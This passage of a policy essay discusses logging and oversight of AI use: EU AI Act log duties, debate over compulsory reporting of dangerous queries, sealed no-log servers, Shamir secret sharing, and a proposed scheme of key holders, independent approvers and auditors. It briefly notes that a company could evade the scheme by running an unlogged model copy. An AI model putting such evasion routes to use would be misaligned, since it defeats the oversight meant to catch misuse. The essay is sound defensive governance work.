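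The overseers have real power because they have access to the system and can act before anyone uses the results. The agreement also requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check the Treasury's requests for data before SWIFT complies, but this worked less well at first. In 2011, Europol's data protection supervisors complained that the written requests were too general for Europol to check meaningfully. As with the FBI's drop-down list of reasons, a second organisation's approval was of little use because that organisation had no specific facts to judge.

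Outside auditors of an AI company's log would need secure funding, access to the logging system itself, protection from dismissal by the company, and someone to report to who can force a change.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the company that provides such a system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets a similar duty for organisations that use the system. Other laws can change the period, especially data protection law, which generally requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it. Authorities can ask the provider for its logs.

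The duties depend on how someone uses the AI. The law's list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, deciding who receives public benefits, and controlling safety in the water supply. A system that decided when to shut down a pump for safety would probably be on the list, but the engineer's office assistant probably would not.

Even for high-risk uses, the law does not clearly require anyone to keep prompts. It requires logs of "events" that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

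A company that sells software for assessing benefit claims could argue that it is enough to log the time, model version and decision. A regulator could reply that nobody can explain a bad decision without seeing what the caseworker asked. The regulator's argument is stronger when the model's answer depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt, but courts have not yet decided the question.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude. The companies behind the most capable ones must track and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to store everyone's prompts. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most of the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

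Customer-held storage can also put the legal duty to retain logs on the customer, even when the AI company has "zero data retention." If a European bank uses Claude to assess loan applications and Anthropic holds no log, the bank controls the logs and must keep them for at least six months. The 30-day copy it keeps for Anthropic's monitoring would not be enough.

### Whether companies should have to report to the government

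Congress could go further and require AI companies to monitor their customers and report dangerous use. It has two existing systems to copy.

American banks must look for signs of crime and send suspicious activity reports to the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN. They are not allowed to tell the customer about a report. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

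Many of the suspicious activity reports that banks file lead to no investigation. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks that wants lighter rules, published a survey of 19 banks. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, the police followed up on a median of 4% of reports. That figure understates how much the police use the reports, because they can search the database without contacting the bank. Still, most of the people in such a database probably never face an investigation.

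The law on child abuse material is narrower. American companies must report apparent abuse images they know about, but the same law exempts them from any duty to search. Congress has a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If Congress ordered AI companies to examine everyone's conversations, a court might treat the companies as the government's agents and exclude the evidence they found.

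Banks avoid much of this problem because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their banks' records. The court might treat chatbot conversations differently. In 2018 it ruled that police generally need a warrant for phone companies' long-term location records, even though customers share that information with the companies.

#### The case for a duty

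The dispute over Fable 5 is a good argument for making monitoring compulsory. Anthropic required more retention than its main rival, its customers complained, and it changed its policy within three months. Customer-held storage may be just as safe. But if a company can lose business by monitoring more closely, competition will push companies to monitor less, and a common rule would remove that pressure.

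A law could also specify when a company should report someone. OpenAI's staff had to decide this themselves before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, under a standard the company later changed. A company with a legal standard to follow may be less likely to report people just to protect itself from lawsuits.

#### The danger of a state record

A duty could, however, give the government a large collection of innocent people's questions. In the earlier invented example, two checks on a billion daily conversations left 855 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If the company had to report all of them, the government would receive:

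1,855 × 365 ≈ 677,000 reports a year

1,000 × 365 = 365,000 reports a year about harmless conversations

These reports would come from one company, and some would concern novelists researching a poisoning or students asking about a banned group. A conversation can show what a person believes and fears, whereas a bank reports only that someone moved money in a suspicious way.

An agency could also start using the reports for other purposes. Congress passed the law behind bank reporting in 1970 mainly to catch tax evaders and organised criminals, and extended it after 2001 to help find terrorists. The FBI's search for 19,000 political donors shows that staff may misuse a database even when the law limits its purpose. People would also have more reason to avoid lawful questions if they knew that a chatbot might report them than if they knew only that a company kept a log.

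The argument for a duty to report is much stronger if the duty is narrow. Companies could report only a few severe dangers, such as preparations for a biological attack, and only after a person had reviewed the conversation. The first report could omit the text of the conversation, which the police could then read only with a warrant or in an emergency. The agency could delete reports that it had not confirmed within a fixed period. For less severe misuse, companies could publish how many accounts they had closed and give the government no names.

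Such a law would catch fewer people than one modelled closely on banking, but it would let the government respond to the most serious threats without collecting the questions of everyone a classifier had ever flagged.

### Systems that keep no readable log

Some companies have built AI services in which their own staff cannot read users' requests. In June 2024, for example, Apple described Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone.

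Before sending a request, the phone checks a signed statement of what software the server is running, and it sends nothing unless that software appears in a public, tamper-evident list. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it, and an outside company's relay hides the phone's internet address. The server discards the request after answering it.

Apple left out the remote-access tools that engineers normally use to investigate faults, so its staff cannot read a request even during an emergency. Only a fixed set of technical measurements can leave the server. Outside researchers can inspect the software Apple publishes and earn up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing, both from 2025, use similar ideas.

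This is stronger than an ordinary zero-retention promise because the user's phone checks part of it. If a court ordered Apple to start keeping requests, Apple would have to change the software and publish the new version before phones would use it, and researchers might notice the change. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, and a flaw in the software could expose requests as they arrive.

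The servers can block a request immediately, but investigators lose almost everything else:

- They cannot search old requests when they learn about a new kind of attack.
- They cannot connect harmless-looking requests that belong to one scheme.
- They cannot establish what the model told someone who later came to harm, unless that person kept a copy.

That loss is acceptable for a service that mostly rewrites emails and summarises messages, but it would be harder to defend for a model that can find unknown software flaws. Criminals and companies with valuable secrets would be among those most attracted to an unlogged version, and the provider would have trouble telling them apart.

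A company could preserve some oversight by letting the sealed server release a few facts. For example, the server could report that it had blocked 40 requests about toxins that day without revealing who sent them. Investigators would know that someone was trying to get this information and could improve the classifier, but they could find the person only if somebody held the sender's identity or the text of the requests in a form that could be opened later.

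### How to split a key

A log can be encrypted so that no organisation can read it alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret key among several parties so that any group of them of a chosen size can recover it together.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three parties should be able to find it. Someone picks a random number, say 3, and draws a line that starts at the secret:

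f(x) = 7 + 3x

The first party receives f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 13 and the third f(3) = 16. Together, the first and second parties can calculate that the line rises by 3 each time, so it must start at 10 − 3 = 7. The first party alone cannot work out the starting value, because a line through its point could start anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing.

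The number of shares needed is a compromise between security and speed. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance in a given year of misusing its share or losing it to a thief, and a 5% chance of being unavailable when investigators need it. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Shares needed | Chance of improper access in a year | Chance that investigators have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the whole key | 5% | 5% |
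| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of the three holders to agree is better than relying on a single holder in both respects. Requiring all three is safer still, but it would delay one investigation in seven and let any holder block an investigation into itself.

The holders' independence matters because three organisations with the same software supplier could lose their shares in one attack, and a government could order three organisations in its own country to cooperate. At least one holder should therefore use different systems, and for the most sensitive logs one should be in another country.

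### A worked arrangement

Who should hold the keys depends on whose queries are in the log, because the likely suspects differ. In each row below, any two of the three key holders can open a logged conversation.

| Whose queries | Who stores the encrypted text | Who holds the three shares | Who approves a disputed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | The customer, in its own cloud account | Customer, AI company, independent body | Independent body |
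| Ordinary users | AI company | User's device, AI company, independent body | Independent body |
| AI company's staff and internal agents | A host outside the company | AI company, independent body, second outside body | Either outside body |
| Government officials | The agency, with a copy elsewhere | Agency, inspector general, court | Inspector general or court |

The third row is the most important difference from current practice. The two outside bodies could open an executive's queries without the company's consent, and the company would need an outsider's consent to open a safety researcher's queries. In the second row, people can still read their own old chats, because their device and the AI company together have enough shares.

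Each conversation would be encrypted with its own key, so decrypting one would not expose the rest. Monitoring software would check the text before encrypting it and keep short, well-protected descriptions for finding patterns. That software should run on hardware that can report which program it has loaded.

Every hour, the company would send outside witnesses the log's root, the short code that exposes later changes. Since the root reveals no conversations, the witnesses only need to be unwilling to help the company cheat. A rival AI company, a consumer group and a foreign regulator would make a good set.

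#### The engineer's question again

Suppose that on the night the engineer asks about the pumps, twenty other accounts ask similar questions about other water companies. The monitoring software raises an alert that lists a category, a severity and the account numbers, but not the text of the queries.

A reviewer at the AI company writes down why the pattern is suspicious and asks Northmoor Water to explain. Northmoor's security officer opens the conversation with the reviewer's help, finds job 5512 in the maintenance records and confirms that the engineer was on duty. The officer tells the reviewer, and the case ends without anyone at the AI company reading the prompt. The software has to combine the shares on Northmoor's computer so that only Northmoor sees the result.

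If Northmoor does not reply within 24 hours, the reviewer can apply to the independent body. The body's approver checks that the written reason contains specific facts about this account. If the time, account and tool calls would answer the reviewer's question, the approver can release only those. Otherwise the body combines its share with the AI company's and opens that one conversation. If lives seem to be at risk, the approver can act at once and write a fuller explanation the next day. The police receive text only with a warrant or in a similar emergency.

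The system records every request to read a conversation, including those the approver refuses. The FBI left refused requests out of its records of sensitive searches.

#### Who audits the readers

A separate auditor would check the reviewers and approvers, because the independent body should not judge its own decisions. It could start with how much there is to check. If all 1,855 daily alerts in the invented example needed approval and each took five minutes, the independent body would need about 19 approvers working eight hours a day:

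1,855 × 5 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 8 ≈ 19

That is affordable for a company with a billion conversations a day. Auditing all the approvals would be much harder, because there would be 677,000 a year, about 74 times as many as the searches the Justice Department's lawyers reviewed. The auditor could check every reading of staff and officials' queries and a random sample of the others. It should choose the sample itself and examine some alerts that reviewers dismissed, in case the reviewers were protecting someone.

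All AI companies above a certain size could pay for the auditor and the independent body through a compulsory fee, so that neither had to please any single company. The leaders of both could serve fixed terms and wait some years before taking a job at a company they had overseen. The auditor would publish how many logged conversations people had opened, how often doing so broke the rules and how long each company took to fix the cause. If a company failed to act, a regulator or court would need the power to restrict its use of the model.

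Even this arrangement would fail if the AI company secretly ran a copy of its model outside the logging system. The auditor would therefore also need access to the company's data centres and records of chip use, which no key holder can provide.
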